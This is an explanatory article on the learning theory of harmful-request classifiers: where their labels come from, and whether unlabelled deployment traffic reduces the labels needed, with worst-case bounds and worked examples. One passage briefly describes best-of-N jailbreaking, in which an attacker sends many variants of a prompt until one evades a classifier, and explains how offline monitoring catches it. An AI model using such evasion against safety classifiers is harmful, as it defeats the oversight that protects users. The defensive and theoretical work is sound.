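# Can unlabelled deployment traffic reduce the labels needed to train harmful-request classifiers?

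## What are harmful-request classifiers trained on, and what would saving labels mean?

A harmful-request classifier is a model that marks a request to an AI system as harmful or benign under a written policy. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (Khatri, Prabhu and Neogi, 2026) explains that companies offering chatbots usually run the classifier as a separate guard model, which reads the user's prompt before it reaches the main language model and the reply before it reaches the user. In *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025), Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, says that after a harmful verdict the system may add instructions that steer the reply, stop the reply, or pass the case on for a warning or account closure.

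The policy is a document that people write and revise. Rao, Han and colleagues (2024) describe an open moderation model from the Allen Institute for AI in *WildGuard*. They told their reviewers to count a request as harmful if it asks, directly or implicitly, for things such as hateful or sexually explicit language, help with fraud, disinformation, or private facts about a person. OpenAI's 2022 moderation policy had five top-level categories (sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment), some with grades of severity. A classifier learns such a policy from labelled examples, which are requests paired with the correct verdict. Developers get these verdicts from three main sources.

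### Where the labels come from

A red-team prompt is a request that a tester writes to probe a system. It often needs no separate labelling, because a tester who tries to write a harmful request usually succeeds. *Reflex-Guard* (2026), a lightweight prompt filter, labels its prompts entirely by source. Its training set has 13,000 prompts from Anthropic's public red-teaming collection, all counted as harmful, and 13,000 from AlpacaEval, a collection of everyday instructions, all counted as benign. This labelling takes no extra work once the prompts exist. But any difference between the two collections, such as length or tone, also separates the two labels, so a classifier can learn that difference instead of recognising harm.

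Writing good attacks is expensive. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Sharma, Tong and colleagues paid $95,000 to testers who spent an estimated 4,720 hours attacking Anthropic's classifiers, or about $20 an hour across everyone who tried. The top reward for a skilled attacker is far higher. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) puts it at about $520 an hour, assuming a high-quality attack takes 50 hours to find. Both payments were for testing classifiers rather than for training labels, but they give an idea of what skilled adversarial writing costs.

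Synthetic prompts are cheaper because a language model writes requests to a specification, which also supplies the label. About 87% of WildGuard's 86,759 training items are synthetic. Rao and colleagues used GPT-4 to recheck labels, then had people audit 500 of them. GPT-4 agreed with the human majority 92% of the time on whether the prompt was harmful. *GLiGuard* (2026) reuses WildGuard's labels and adds the type of harm and the style of attack with GPT-4.1, but only for the unsafe items, which reduces the labelling cost. Anthropic's classifiers also learn mainly from synthetic prompts.

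Reviewed user requests are the training data most like the requests a deployed classifier will receive. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI collected them. The team drew a large random sample from OpenAI's traffic, masked personal information, scored the sample with the current classifier, and sent a selection to human annotators. They did this because classifiers they had trained on public datasets did badly on OpenAI's traffic. Real requests were usually much longer than those in the public datasets, and many contained worked examples for the model to imitate.

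The pay for such review is modest. WildGuard's annotators earned an average of $17.78 an hour, and all the human work, including qualifying rounds and bonuses, cost $4,305. *SEA-Guard* (2026), a classifier for Southeast Asian languages, employed 32 graduate students, all native speakers, at $18 an hour. But one annotator is seldom enough to settle a label. *TWGuard* (2026), a case study in adapting a safety filter to a local language, used automatic scores to reduce the number of samples, then gave each remaining one to at least two annotators, who discussed their disagreements.

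Annotators often disagree. The three annotators who labelled each WildGuard item reached a Fleiss kappa of 0.55 on whether a prompt was harmful, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. *DT-Guard* (2026), which starts from 1.9 million raw samples, has a separate "Borderline" label for cases where three votes split two to one. At OpenAI, Markov and colleagues held regular sessions to go over ambiguous cases with annotators, audited the results, and relabelled a whole batch of suspect examples if more than 30% of an audited portion was wrong. So the cost of a label includes writing instructions, getting second and third opinions, checking the results and, for some examples, finding a reviewer who knows enough chemistry or Burmese.

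### Why traffic is plentiful and unlabelled

Deployment traffic means the requests that real users send to a system in service. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) counted 2,627 million messages a day on ChatGPT's consumer plans in June 2025, almost six times as many as a year earlier. OpenAI has since passed one billion active users, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026). If reviewers paid $18 an hour each judged one message a minute, labelling one day of the June 2025 traffic would cost close to $790 million.

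Companies also restrict who may read the messages. Chatterji and colleagues used language models to sort about a million of them by topic and purpose after software removed personal details, and no person saw any of the messages. By default, Anthropic doesn't let its staff read the conversations it retains, but human review can follow when, for example, an automated system flags something. Some large customers get stricter terms. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* reports that Anthropic employees do no human review under a scheme that keeps a customer's logs in the customer's own cloud. Because of such rules, the requests people label tend to be ones that a classifier already found suspicious, which are far from a random sample.

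"Unlabelled" here means that nobody has established the correct answer, although a classifier may have scored every request. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Perez and Sharma, 2026) describes a system in which small classifiers screen all traffic and pass suspicious exchanges to larger ones. Their outputs are predictions, and a new classifier trained on them as if they were correct labels would copy the old classifiers' mistakes.

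### Error, confidence and the VC dimension

To say what it would mean for traffic to replace labels, learning theory reduces the problem to a few quantities. Let x be a request and y its correct label, 1 for harmful and 0 for benign. Suppose that one fixed probability distribution P generates the pairs (x, y). Examples are i.i.d., short for independent and identically distributed, if each comes from P without regard to the others. The hypothesis class H is the set of classifiers from which a learning method chooses, such as every possible setting of the weights in one neural network. The error of a classifier h is the probability that it mislabels a fresh request:

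err(h) = P(h(x) ≠ y).

Any training sample can be unlucky, so a guarantee needs two tolerances. The user accepts an error of up to ε, and a probability of up to δ that the error is larger than that. PAC learning ("probably approximately correct") requires error at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ, whatever the distribution of inputs. The label complexity is the number m of labelled examples needed to meet this requirement.

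A problem is realizable if some classifier in H makes no errors. Agnostic learning drops that assumption and aims for an error within ε of the lowest error in H. The agnostic setting seems to describe harmful requests more accurately, because reviewers often disagree about the same prompt, but the realizable setting is easier to follow and is where much of the theory starts.

Take the simplest case. A developer already has a score for each request, harmful requests all score above some unknown cut-off, and benign ones all score below it. Only the cut-off remains to learn. One method is to put it at the lowest score among the labelled harmful examples. The only possible mistakes are then harmful requests that score between the true cut-off and the chosen one. Now consider the band of scores just above the true cut-off that contains a share ε of all requests. The error can exceed ε only if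 none of the m labelled examples landed in that band, and the probability of this is (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). To bring it down to δ,

m = (1/ε) ln(1/δ)

labels are enough. For an error of 1% with 95% confidence, that comes to 300.

However, an error of 1% may be too high to be useful. If harmful requests have prevalence π, meaning they make up a share π of the traffic, a classifier that marks everything benign has error π. Harmful requests are rare, so the guarantee is useful only if ε is well below an already small π. In this example, each tenfold cut in ε requires ten times as many labels.

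Most classifiers have to learn more than one cut-off, and the VC dimension measures how much more. A hypothesis class shatters a set of inputs if it can label that set in every possible way, and its VC dimension d is the size of the largest set it shatters. For example, a cut-off on a line can be placed to label a single request either harmful or benign. But cut-offs can't shatter two requests with different scores, because no cut-off marks the lower one harmful and the higher one benign, so d = 1.

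Linear classifiers on n features have VC dimension d = n + 1. With two features, each request is a point on a plane, and each classifier is a straight line with "harmful" on one side. Lines can label the three corners of a triangle in all eight possible ways, but they can't produce every labelling of four points. If the four points form a four-sided figure, no line separates one pair of opposite corners from the other. If one point lies inside the triangle formed by the other three, no line separates it from them. In a realistic example, Khatri and colleagues detect harmful prompts from 4,096 numbers read from a language model's last layer. A linear classifier on those numbers would have d = 4,097. Their own classifier is a six-layer network with 12.6 million weights, and its VC dimension is higher still.

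### Inductive, semi-supervised and transductive learning

Unlabelled requests can serve as extra training data, or they can be the requests that need labels. *Minimax Lower Bounds for Realizable Transductive Classification* (Tolstikhin and Lopez-Paz, 2016) compares the resulting problems. The table follows that comparison and adds the nearest practical case.

| Setting | What the method receives | What it has to label | Nearest practical case |
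|---|---|---|---|
| Inductive, labels only | m labelled requests | Future requests from P | Blocking requests as they arrive, with a classifier that learned from labelled examples alone |
| Semi-supervised | m labelled and u unlabelled requests | Future requests from P | Blocking requests as they arrive, with a classifier that also learned from stored traffic |
| Transductive | m labelled and u unlabelled requests | Those same u requests | Reviewing yesterday's logs |

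Semi-supervised learning has an inductive aim, which means the classifier must work on requests that nobody has seen yet. In transductive learning, the error is the fraction of the u visible requests that the method gets wrong, and future requests are not counted.

Transductive learning comes in two versions, both due to the statistician Vladimir Vapnik. In the first, there is a fixed pool of m + u requests, and m of them are chosen at random to be labelled. For example, a company might store a million requests from yesterday and have reviewers judge a random thousand. It then has every request it needs to classify and lacks only the other 999,000 labels. In the second version, the labelled and unlabelled requests are all fresh i.i.d. draws from P. The method has the same information as a semi-supervised method, but it is judged on the unlabelled requests it was given rather than on new ones.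 Transduction looks easier because the method sees the test requests in advance, and Tolstikhin and Lopez-Paz examined whether it is.

Companies do both jobs under other names. Anthropic runs "real-time classifier guards", which can block an answer while the model is producing it, and "offline monitoring", which reviews traffic afterwards. Real-time blocking is an inductive problem, while offline monitoring resembles a transductive one if the aim is to label the logs themselves.

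Some advantages of offline monitoring have nothing to do with transduction. Anthropic points out that a monitoring classifier can outperform a real-time one because it does not face the same limits on delay and computation. A bigger or slower model would provide this benefit even if it read each request in isolation. Reading requests together provides a different benefit. In best-of-N jailbreaking, an example Anthropic gives, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of one prompt in the hope that one gets through. A single variation may look harmless, but the cluster reveals the attack. In this case, the unlabelled requests carry information about one another's labels, which a transductive method would need.

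Reviewing logs comes too late to block an answer that a user has already read, but it can uncover new attacks, lead to account closures, and produce labels for training the next version of the live classifier. Anthropic says it can often adjust its classifiers within one to ten days of learning about a vulnerability. A method that does well only on logs already collected is therefore still useful, but it does not solve the problem of classifying new requests as they arrive.

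### What counts as a saving

For a fixed hypothesis class H, error ε and failure probability δ, let m₀ be the smallest number of labels with which some method can meet the target using labelled requests alone. Let mᵤ be the smallest number when the method also receives u unlabelled requests. A method can always ignore the unlabelled requests, so mᵤ is never larger than m₀. The question is how much smaller it is, if at all. Cutting the labels by a constant factor, such as a half, would be useful, but the number needed would still grow at the same rate as the target gets stricter. It would be far more useful if the ratio m₀/mᵤ increased as ε shrinks or d grows.

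For a realizable problem, m₀ is (d + log(1/δ))/ε up to a constant factor. With the 4,097 dimensions of the linear classifier above and an error of 1%, the leading term d/ε is about 410,000 labels, though the unknown constant could make the actual number much larger or smaller. For both m₀ and mᵤ, the requests to be labelled are chosen at random. Methods that choose which requests the reviewers label are called active learning, and any saving from that choice is a separate matter.

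The claim that unlabelled data saves labels can mean quite different things. A guaranteed saving means that mᵤ is below m₀ when each is measured on the distribution that is hardest for it. This is the PAC standard, and it is strict because a single family of difficult distributions is enough to refute the claim.

A saving under stated conditions holds only for certain distributions, such as those in which harmful and benign requests form separate clumps with little in between. The theorem may be correct but not help a company whose users' requests are distributed differently. The condition can also be awkward to check, because finding out whether the clumps match the labels requires labels.

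An observed saving in labels comes from comparing two particular training procedures on particular data. Suppose that 1,000 labels plus a month of traffic match the accuracy of 5,000 labels alone. That is good evidence about those two procedures on that dataset, but a better-tuned procedure might have done as well with 1,000 labels and no traffic. A large saving on the requests that people actually send is also compatible with a proof about the worst case.

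Rao and colleagues retrained WildGuard without its 1,888 real user requests, about 2% of the training set. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell from 70.8 to 60.5 on ToxicChat, a test set of real requests to a public chatbot. On WildGuard's own, largely synthetic test set, it fell only from 88.9 to 88.7. This is evidence that real requests are valuable to train on. But OpenAI's moderation classifier had labelled those requests, so the experiment removed the requests and their labels together and doesn't measure how much the requests would have helped without labels.

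## Does seeing the unlabelled requests reduce the labels needed in the worst case?

In the worst case, seeing the unlabelled requests in advance reduces the number of labels needed by at most a constant factor. Tolstikhin and Lopez-Paz proved this in realizable transductive learning for any procedure that turns labelled and unlabelled examples into classifications. In *Optimal Mistake Bounds for Transductive Online Learning*, Shafer, Chase and colleagues (2025) consider whether unlabelled data is useful in PAC learning as a whole and conclude that "the short answer is NO". It does help in a different model, where requests arrive in sequence.

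### The lower bound

Tolstikhin and Lopez-Paz study both of Vapnik's versions of transductive learning. One uses a fixed pool of N = m + u requests, and the other uses fresh draws from P. The fixed pool gives the learner more information because it contains every request the classifier will be tested on, and only u labels are missing. With fresh draws, the learner still has to estimate how common each request is.

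The theorems assume that the VC dimension d is finite and at least 2, that the problem is realizable, and that there are at least as many unlabelled requests as labelled ones (m ≤ u). Deployment traffic easily meets the last condition. Realizability is doubtful for harmful requests, but assuming it makes the result more striking, because the bound holds even when every label is correct.

The paper proves a lower bound on the minimax error. A learner's worst-case error is its error on the problem where it does worst, and the minimax error is the lowest worst-case error any learner can achieve. The bound therefore applies to the worst-case error of every possible learner.

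In both versions, for small ε and δ, a learner needs at least

m = C · (d + log(1/δ))/ε

labels, where C is a constant that does not depend on the hypothesis class or the learner. With fewer, there is some problem on which the learner's error is at least ε with probability at least δ. This is the same order as m₀, the number of labels needed without any traffic. The number of unlabelled requests, u, does not appear in the formula, so collecting a billion of them instead of a million leaves the bound where it was.

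For the expected error, meaning the error averaged over the random choice of data, Tolstikhin and Lopez-Paz also give explicit constants. On its hardest problem, every learner has an expected error of at least

(d − 1)/(2em) · (1 − 1/m) with fresh draws, and

(d − 1)/(16m) with a fixed pool,

where e is about 2.718. The fixed-pool bound also requires at least nine labels, and both require m to be at least d − 1.

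### Why the learner has to guess

The proof builds a hard problem from a shattered set. For example, straight lines shatter the three corners of a triangle. If reviewers have labelled two corners, one line fits both labels and puts the third corner on the harmful side, and another fits both and puts it on the benign side, so the two labels give no information about the third.

For fresh draws, the construction uses d inputs that the hypothesis class shatters. Each of the first d − 1 has probability 1/m, so that they are rare, and the last has all the remaining probability. A separate fair coin toss decides whether each input is harmful. The problem is realizable however the coins land, because the class can produce every labelling of a shattered set.

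All m labelled draws miss a given rare input with probability (1 − 1/m)^m, which is close to 1/e, or 37%. When that happens, the learner has no information about how this input's coin landed, because the labels it does have come from other coins. The unlabelled copies show how often the input occurs, but they would look the same whichever way the coin landed. Any label the learner predicts for this input is therefore wrong with probability one half.

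Each rare input makes up a share 1/m of the traffic, so it contributes 1/m × (1 − 1/m)^m × 1/2 to the expected error. Adding up the d − 1 rare inputs gives

(d − 1)/(2m) · (1 − 1/m)^m,

which is at least the fresh-draw bound above. This is an average over the coin tosses. At least one particular set of labels must be as bad as the average or worse, so for every learner there is a fixed problem, with no coins left in it, on which the learner does this badly.

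The fixed-pool proof uses numbers of copies in place of probabilities. In the earlier example, a company stores a million requests and has reviewers judge a random thousand. Suppose the pool contains 100 rare requests, each repeated 1,000 times, and 900,000 copies of one common request. On average, reviewers label one copy of each rare request, but for about 37 of the 100 they label none. The learner can see that the 1,000 copies of each of those 37 are identical, but it still has to guess whether the request is harmful, and a wrong guess misclassifies all 1,000 copies. About half the guesses are wrong, which produces about 18,000 errors, or 1.8% of the unlabelled requests.

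The term log(1/δ)/ε has a simpler origin. Suppose the developer again has a score for every request and lacks only the cut-off, and that nearly all requests share one low score and are benign, while a share just above ε have one high score. The high-scoring requests are harmful if the true cut-off lies between the two scores and benign if it lies above both. The m labels miss all the high-scoring requests with probability about (1 − ε)^m. If they do, the learner has to guess, and in one of the two cases it guesses wrong at least half the time. To keep the chance of failure at 5% with ε = 1%, any learner therefore needs about 230 labels, however much unlabelled traffic it has. Placing the cut-off at the lowest labelled harmful score needs 300 labels and no unlabelled traffic.

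### Knowing the whole distribution

More traffic gives a better estimate of how common each request is. In the limit, the learner would know the distribution of inputs exactly. Golovnev, Pál and Szörényi (2019) study this ideal case in *The information-theoretic value of unlabeled data in semi-supervised learning* and point out that the standard hard distribution does not depend on the learner. The learner can therefore be told the shattered inputs and their exact probabilities beforehand and still need on the order of (d + log(1/δ))/ε labels, because the correct labels are set by coin flips whose results it doesn't know.

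They also compare learners with and without this knowledge on each distribution separately. When the hypothesis class contains every possible function on its inputs, they find no gap on any distribution. For some other classes, the knowledge helps on some distributions, but a worst-case bound does not show this.

The argument also applies to semi-supervised learning. A future request has the same probability as before of being any given rare input, and if no reviewer has labelled that input, the learner again has to guess. So the expected error on future requests is also at least (d − 1)/(2em) · (1 − 1/m). This limit is the same whether a company blocks requests as they arrive or reviews yesterday's logs.

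Using the traffic can even make a classifier worse. Mey and Loog's survey *Semi-Supervised Learning and Improved Generalization* (2020) describes a result by Krijthe and Loog (2018). For a common family of classifiers, under mild conditions, the unlabelled requests always have some labelling on which the semi-supervised learner does worse than its labels-only counterpart. For example, if the traffic causes a learner to change its verdict on a shattered request that is equally likely to be harmful or harmless, the change is an improvement under one label and a mistake under the other.

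### Learners that ignore the traffic

Showing that traffic does not greatly reduce the labels needed requires both a lower bound for learners with traffic and a labels-only learner that comes close to that bound. With the lower bound alone, learners without traffic might still need far more labels, which would make the traffic valuable.

For decades the best general guarantee fell short by a logarithm. The plainest method, empirical risk minimization, picks any classifier in the class with the fewest mistakes on the labelled examples. In a realizable problem that means no mistakes, and the number of labels that is always enough is of order

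(d log(1/ε) + log(1/δ))/ε.

The extra factor log(1/ε) is about 7 at an error of 0.1%. *The Optimal Sample Complexity of PAC Learning* (Hanneke, 2015) removed it by taking a majority vote among classifiers, each fitted to a different subset of the labelled examples. The subsets overlap heavily.

Voting helps because two such classifiers rarely make the same mistake. Suppose one of them, h, is often wrong. A batch of labelled examples that played no part in choosing h will then include many from the region where h fails. A second classifier, g, that fits the whole batch gets all those examples right, so it is unlikely to be wrong in much of that region. Hanneke arranges the subsets recursively. Whenever the full vote is wrong about a request, there is a probability of at least 1/12 that both classifiers in a randomly picked pair of this kind are wrong about it. The error of the vote is therefore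 at most 12 times the rate of shared mistakes, which reduces the number of labels needed to order (d + log(1/δ))/ε.

Hanneke's method is slow because it builds a very large number of subsets. Larsen (2022), *Bagging is an Optimal PAC Learner*, proves a bound of the same order for bagging, a textbook method from 1996. Bagging draws random resamples of the labelled data, trains a classifier on each, and takes a majority vote. A logarithmic number of resamples is enough for the bound to hold. Bagging therefore matches, up to a constant factor, the best guarantee any method can achieve with the unlabelled traffic, even though it uses only the labelled data.

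Tolstikhin and Lopez-Paz conclude from the two sets of bounds that transductive learning is in general as hard as inductive learning, and that unlabelled data gives no significant help without further assumptions. They also conclude that lower bounds for the fresh-draw version yield lower bounds for supervised and semi-supervised learning. These results describe how the number of labels grows as ε shrinks or d increases. Finding out how large the constant factor could be requires a labels-only method with a small constant, but the constant in Hanneke's proof is 1,800.

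### The one-inclusion predictor

Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth devised a method with a much better constant, called the one-inclusion predictor. Suppose it has m labelled requests and has to judge one more. It works as follows:

- List every labelling of the m + 1 requests that some classifier in the class can produce, and draw each labelling as a dot.
- Join two dots with a line if their labellings differ on exactly one request.
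- Put an arrow on every line, without looking at any labels, so that at most d arrows lead away from any dot. Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth proved that this is always possible.
- Find the dots that agree with the m known labels. If there is only one, it gives the verdict. If there are two, they differ only on the new request, so a line joins them, and the predictor follows the arrow.

To count the mistakes, hide each of the m + 1 labels in turn and predict it from the others. The predictor errs on a request exactly when the arrow on the relevant line leads away from the true labelling. At most d arrows do, so it makes at most d mistakes in m + 1 attempts. Since the requests are i.i.d., the new one is equally likely to be any of the m + 1. The expected error is therefore at most

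d/(m + 1).

Rubinstein, Bartlett and Rubinstein (2006) note that this improves on what the PAC-type bounds of the time implied by a logarithmic factor.

In the cut-off example, sorting the requests by score puts the possible labellings in a single chain from "all benign" to "all harmful". If every arrow points towards "all benign", at most one arrow leads away from each dot, as d = 1 requires. The predictor then places the cut-off at the lowest labelled harmful score and marks a new request harmful only if it scores at least that high. The predictor errs only if the new request is the lowest-scoring harmful one of all m + 1 requests, which has probability at most 1/(m + 1).

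The predictor needs no stored traffic. The only unlabelled request it uses is the one it is classifying, which every classifier in use also needs.

### An example with 1,024 features

Suppose a developer represents each request by 1,024 numbers and trains a linear classifier on them, so d = 1,025. The target is an expected error of 0.1%.

With fresh draws, every learner's expected error is at least 1,024/(2em) on its hardest problem, leaving out the factor 1 − 1/m, which is almost exactly 1 here. To bring this down to 0.001, the learner needs

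m = 1,024/(2e × 0.001) ≈ 188,000

labels, however much traffic it has. The one-inclusion predictor reaches the target without traffic once 1,025/(m + 1) is at most 0.001, which takes about 1.02 million labels. Traffic can therefore reduce the worst-case requirement by a factor of at most 2e, or about 5.4. At the rate used earlier for reviewing traffic, $18 an hour and one verdict a minute, the two figures come to about $57,000 and $307,000.

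The ratio stays the same for stricter targets and for larger classes:

| Features | Target expected error | Labels any learner needs, with traffic | Labels that suffice without traffic | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 1% | 18,800 | 102,000 | 5.4 |
| 1,024 | 0.1% | 188,000 | 1.02 million | 5.4 |
| 1,024 | 0.01% | 1.88 million | 10.2 million | 5.4 |
| 4,096 | 0.1% | 753,000 | 4.10 million | 5.4 |

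The saving is at most a factor of 5.4 and may be much smaller. There is no saving on the hard distribution itself, because a learner that memorises the labels it has seen and guesses at random on everything else reaches an expected error of 0.1% with the same 188,000 labels and no traffic.

For 188,000 labels, the hard distribution in this example has 1,024 rare requests, each making up one in 188,000 requests. Together they are 0.54% of the traffic, and the rest is one common request. If the common request is benign and half of the rare ones are harmful, the prevalence π is 0.27%. At ChatGPT's volume in June 2025, each rare request would appear about 14,000 times a day, but the learner would still have no label for 37% of them. If it marked the unlabelled ones benign, it would meet the target of 0.1% error while missing more than a third of the harmful traffic.

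This case is hard partly because the requests to label are chosen at random. A reviewer who could pick one copy of each distinct request would need 1,025 labels, but choosing which requests to label is active learning. It is also hard because the verdict on one request here has no bearing on any other, whereas a real policy usually gives similar requests the same verdict.

### Constants, the fixed pool and noisy labels

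The 5.4 applies to expected error, but PAC learning requires an error of at most ε with high probability, which a low expected error does not guarantee. In *The One-Inclusion Graph Algorithm is not Always Optimal*, Aden-Ali, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2022) constructed versions of the one-inclusion predictor with the best possible expected error but a poor high-probability guarantee. For these versions, no guarantee improves on Markov's inequality, which bounds the chance of an error above ε by the expected error divided by ε. To be 95% sure of an error below 0.1%, a developer would then need an expected error of 0.005% rather than 0.1%, which requires 20 times as many labels.

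Yang (2023), in *Improved Generalization Bounds for Transductive Learning by Transductive Local Complexity*, recounts that the same researchers later found a remedy, which is to train one-inclusion predictors on longer and longer initial stretches of the labelled data and take a majority vote among them. Their bound implies that the vote has an error of at most 9.64 (d + ln(2/δ))/m with probability 1 − δ. For 1,024 features, an error of 0.1% and δ = 1/80, that requires about 9.9 million labels, while the corresponding lower bound from Tolstikhin and Lopez-Paz is about 49,000. The first figure is about 200 times the second, so for high-probability guarantees the two bounds rule out a saving that keeps growing but allow a large fixed one. Loose steps in the proofs may account for much of the gap.

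For expected error, the labels-only figure can't be lowered much in general. In *The one-inclusion graph algorithm is near-optimal for the prediction model of learning*, Li, Long and Srinivasan proved that no algorithm has a bound in terms of d and m alone that improves on d/(m + 1) by more than a factor that approaches 1. A better bound could still exist for linear classifiers.

The fixed-pool version had a gap of a different kind. Tolstikhin and Lopez-Paz could show only that empirical risk minimization has an error of at most

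2(d log(Ne/d) + log(1/δ))/m

on the unlabelled part of the pool. This guarantee gets worse as the pool grows, even though the learner ignores the unlabelled requests. With d = 1,025, enlarging the pool from ten million requests to a billion raises the leading term by 45%. The authors suspected that the log N was avoidable in at least some cases. When the labelled sample is tiny compared with the pool, drawing without replacement is almost the same as drawing i.i.d., because hardly any request would come up twice. For a thousand messages from one day of ChatGPT traffic, the two ways of drawing differ in probability by about 0.0002 at most. They asked whether log N could become log m in general.

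Yang has since answered yes for empirical risk minimization, and removed the logarithm with a different learner. This learner makes the fixed-pool sample look like an i.i.d. one. It puts the m labelled requests in random order and builds a new list of m entries from them. At each step, if the list already contains k different requests, the learner repeats one of them with probability k/N, and otherwise adds the next unused one. Averaged over the reviewers' random selection, the new list has exactly the distribution of m independent draws from the whole pool, so Hanneke's theorem applies to it. The error on the unlabelled part is at most twice the error on the whole pool, because the unlabelled part is at least half of the pool. The error is therefore of order (d + log(1/δ))/m, which closes the gap up to a constant when u ≥ m ≥ d.

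*Even Sharper Bounds for Transductive Learning and Its Applications* (Yang, 2026) then tightened the analysis of empirical risk minimization itself, leaving a factor of about log(m/d). This factor may come from the proof or from the method. Either way, it does not change how much unlabelled traffic helps, because another learner avoids the factor without using the unlabelled requests.

Tolstikhin and Lopez-Paz left the agnostic case of transductive learning open. Their bound is still a lower bound there, because an agnostic learner must also handle realizable problems, but the true requirement is higher. Ordinary agnostic learning requires on the order of (d + log(1/δ))/ε² labels. According to *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning* (2026), plain empirical risk minimization achieves this optimal order, so the majority vote is unnecessary.

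A version of the shattered-set argument explains the square, and it also applies to semi-supervised learning. Suppose all d inputs are equally common and reviewers' verdicts on each one vary, with a slight lean towards harmful or benign fixed in advance by a coin toss. The learner has to find out which way each input leans. Detecting a lean of size ε takes about 1/ε² noisy verdicts, and the learner has to do this for most of the d inputs. An unlabelled copy of an input contains no verdict, so it doesn't help detect the lean. With 1,024 features and ε = 0.1%, the leading term d/ε² is about a billion labels before constants. Reviewers of real requests disagree much less than this construction assumes, so the figure describes the hardest noisy problem, not a typical moderation task.

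## When can unlabelled data reduce the labels needed?

Unlabelled data can greatly reduce the labels needed when the structure of the traffic is related to the correct verdicts, or when it shows that most of the candidate classifiers are nearly interchangeable. This is consistent with the worst-case bounds, which compare each learner on the distribution that is hardest for it. A company has one distribution of requests, and knowing that distribution might help a great deal.

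*Does Unlabeled Data Provably Help?* (Ben-David, Lu and Pál, 2008) conjectures that even on a single distribution, knowing the input distribution exactly reduces the labels needed by at most a constant factor. Under the conjecture, every hypothesis class has a constant c and a labels-only learner that, on every input distribution, needs at most c times as many labels as any learner that knows the distribution. Each learner's labels are counted for whichever correct classifier is hardest for it. The constant may depend on the class, but not on the distribution, ε or δ.

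They proved the conjecture for cut-offs when the scores have a smooth distribution. Placing the cut-off at the lowest labelled harmful score takes ln(1/δ)/ε labels. A learner that knows the distribution can look at the gap between the highest labelled benign score and the lowest labelled harmful score, and place the cut-off so that half the traffic in the gap lies on each side. It can then be wrong about at most half of that traffic, so

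(ln(1/δ) + ln 2)/(2ε)

labels are enough. For an error of 1% with 95% confidence, this reduces the requirement from 300 labels to 184. (The earlier minimum of 230 applied to traffic in which all the doubtful requests share one score, so no cut-off can split them.) For small ε and δ the saving approaches a factor of two, and Ben-David and colleagues proved that no learner can do noticeably better.

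This result holds for any smooth distribution of scores, because replacing each score with its percentile makes the distribution uniform, and a cut-off on scores is still a cut-off on percentiles. Traffic whose scores form two clumps with an almost empty gap between them therefore saves no more labels than evenly spread traffic, unless the developer also assumes that the true cut-off lies in the gap.

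### Covers and the limit on savings

For larger classes of classifiers, the usual way to use a known distribution is to build a cover. The distance between two classifiers is the share of requests on which they disagree. The developer can estimate this from unlabelled traffic, because it doesn't depend on which classifier is right. A set of classifiers is an ε-cover if every classifier in the class is within distance ε of one in the set.

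Benedek and Itai (1991) proposed finding a small ε/2-cover and choosing the classifier in it that makes the fewest mistakes on the labelled requests. As Golovnev and colleagues show in a proof of the result, if the cover contains N classifiers, the number of labels that suffices is of order

(log N + log(1/δ))/ε.

The logarithm appears because the chance that a bad classifier looks good falls by a constant factor with each additional label, and there are at most N bad classifiers to rule out. N is at most about 1/ε raised to a power proportional to the VC dimension d. The bound is therefore at worst about the same as the one for empirical risk minimization, and it can be much smaller.

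Suppose that users send only two different requests and that the classifiers are lines on a plane. There are infinitely many lines, but they can label two points in only four ways, so four lines are enough for a cover. However, a small cover doesn't guarantee that traffic saves labels. A labels-only learner can also solve this problem with just one label for each of the two requests, even without being given the number of requests in advance.

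In *Unlabeled Data Does Provably Help*, Darnstädt, Simon and Szörényi (2013) proved a limit on how much knowing the distribution can reduce the labels needed in the realizable case. If the class includes the classifiers "all harmful" and "all benign", a single labels-only learner needs, for every distribution, at most on the order of d log(1/ε) times as many labels as the best learner that knows the distribution. They allow the labels-only learner an error of 2ε, twice that of the other learner, because no such result holds without this allowance, even for simple classes.

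The main idea of the proof is that a learner that knows the distribution must still distinguish between two classifiers that disagree on a fraction 2ε of requests, which generally takes on the order of log(1/δ)/ε labels. Empirical risk minimization needs at most on the order of d log(1/ε) times that minimum.

So the conjecture holds for any class with finite VC dimension, apart from the factor log(1/ε) and the doubled error. But Darnstädt and colleagues proved that no single constant works for all classes. For a linear classifier on 4,096 features, a factor of order d could mean thousands of times fewer labels, so this limit still allows very large reductions.

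### An example in which the saving grows

Golovnev and colleagues found a class for which savings of order d do occur. Each request has n yes-or-no features, and each classifier, called a projection, reads one of them and marks a request harmful exactly when that feature is present. The VC dimension of this class is log₂ n, rounded down, which is 19 for a million features.

In the distributions they study, one feature is present in half of all requests. Every other feature is present in a small share p of requests, independently of the rest. Any two rare features disagree on fewer than 2p of the requests, so one rare feature can stand in for all of them. The common feature and one rare feature therefore form a cover of size two. A learner that knows the distribution reaches an error of 4p with

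12 ln(2/δ)/p

labels, however many features there are.

A labels-only learner has to rule out coincidences. Suppose that the common feature is the correct one. If n is large enough, many rare features will also happen to match all m labels, and the learner can't tell which of the matching features is the right one. Traffic would settle this immediately, because only one feature is present in half of it. Golovnev and colleagues proved that with no more than

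ln n/(3 ln(1/p))

labels, every labels-only learner has a problem on which its error exceeds 1/16 with probability above 1/16. This number grows with log n, while the requirement for a learner that knows the distribution stays fixed.

The proven gap appears only when the number of features, n, is far larger than any real classifier could have, though. With p = 1/64 and δ = 1/16, both results refer to an error of 1/16. The learner that knows the distribution is guaranteed to succeed with 2,662 labels. The lower bound for labels-only learners is ln n divided by about 12.5, which is only 1.7 labels for a billion features and doesn't reach 2,662 until n is about 10^14,424.

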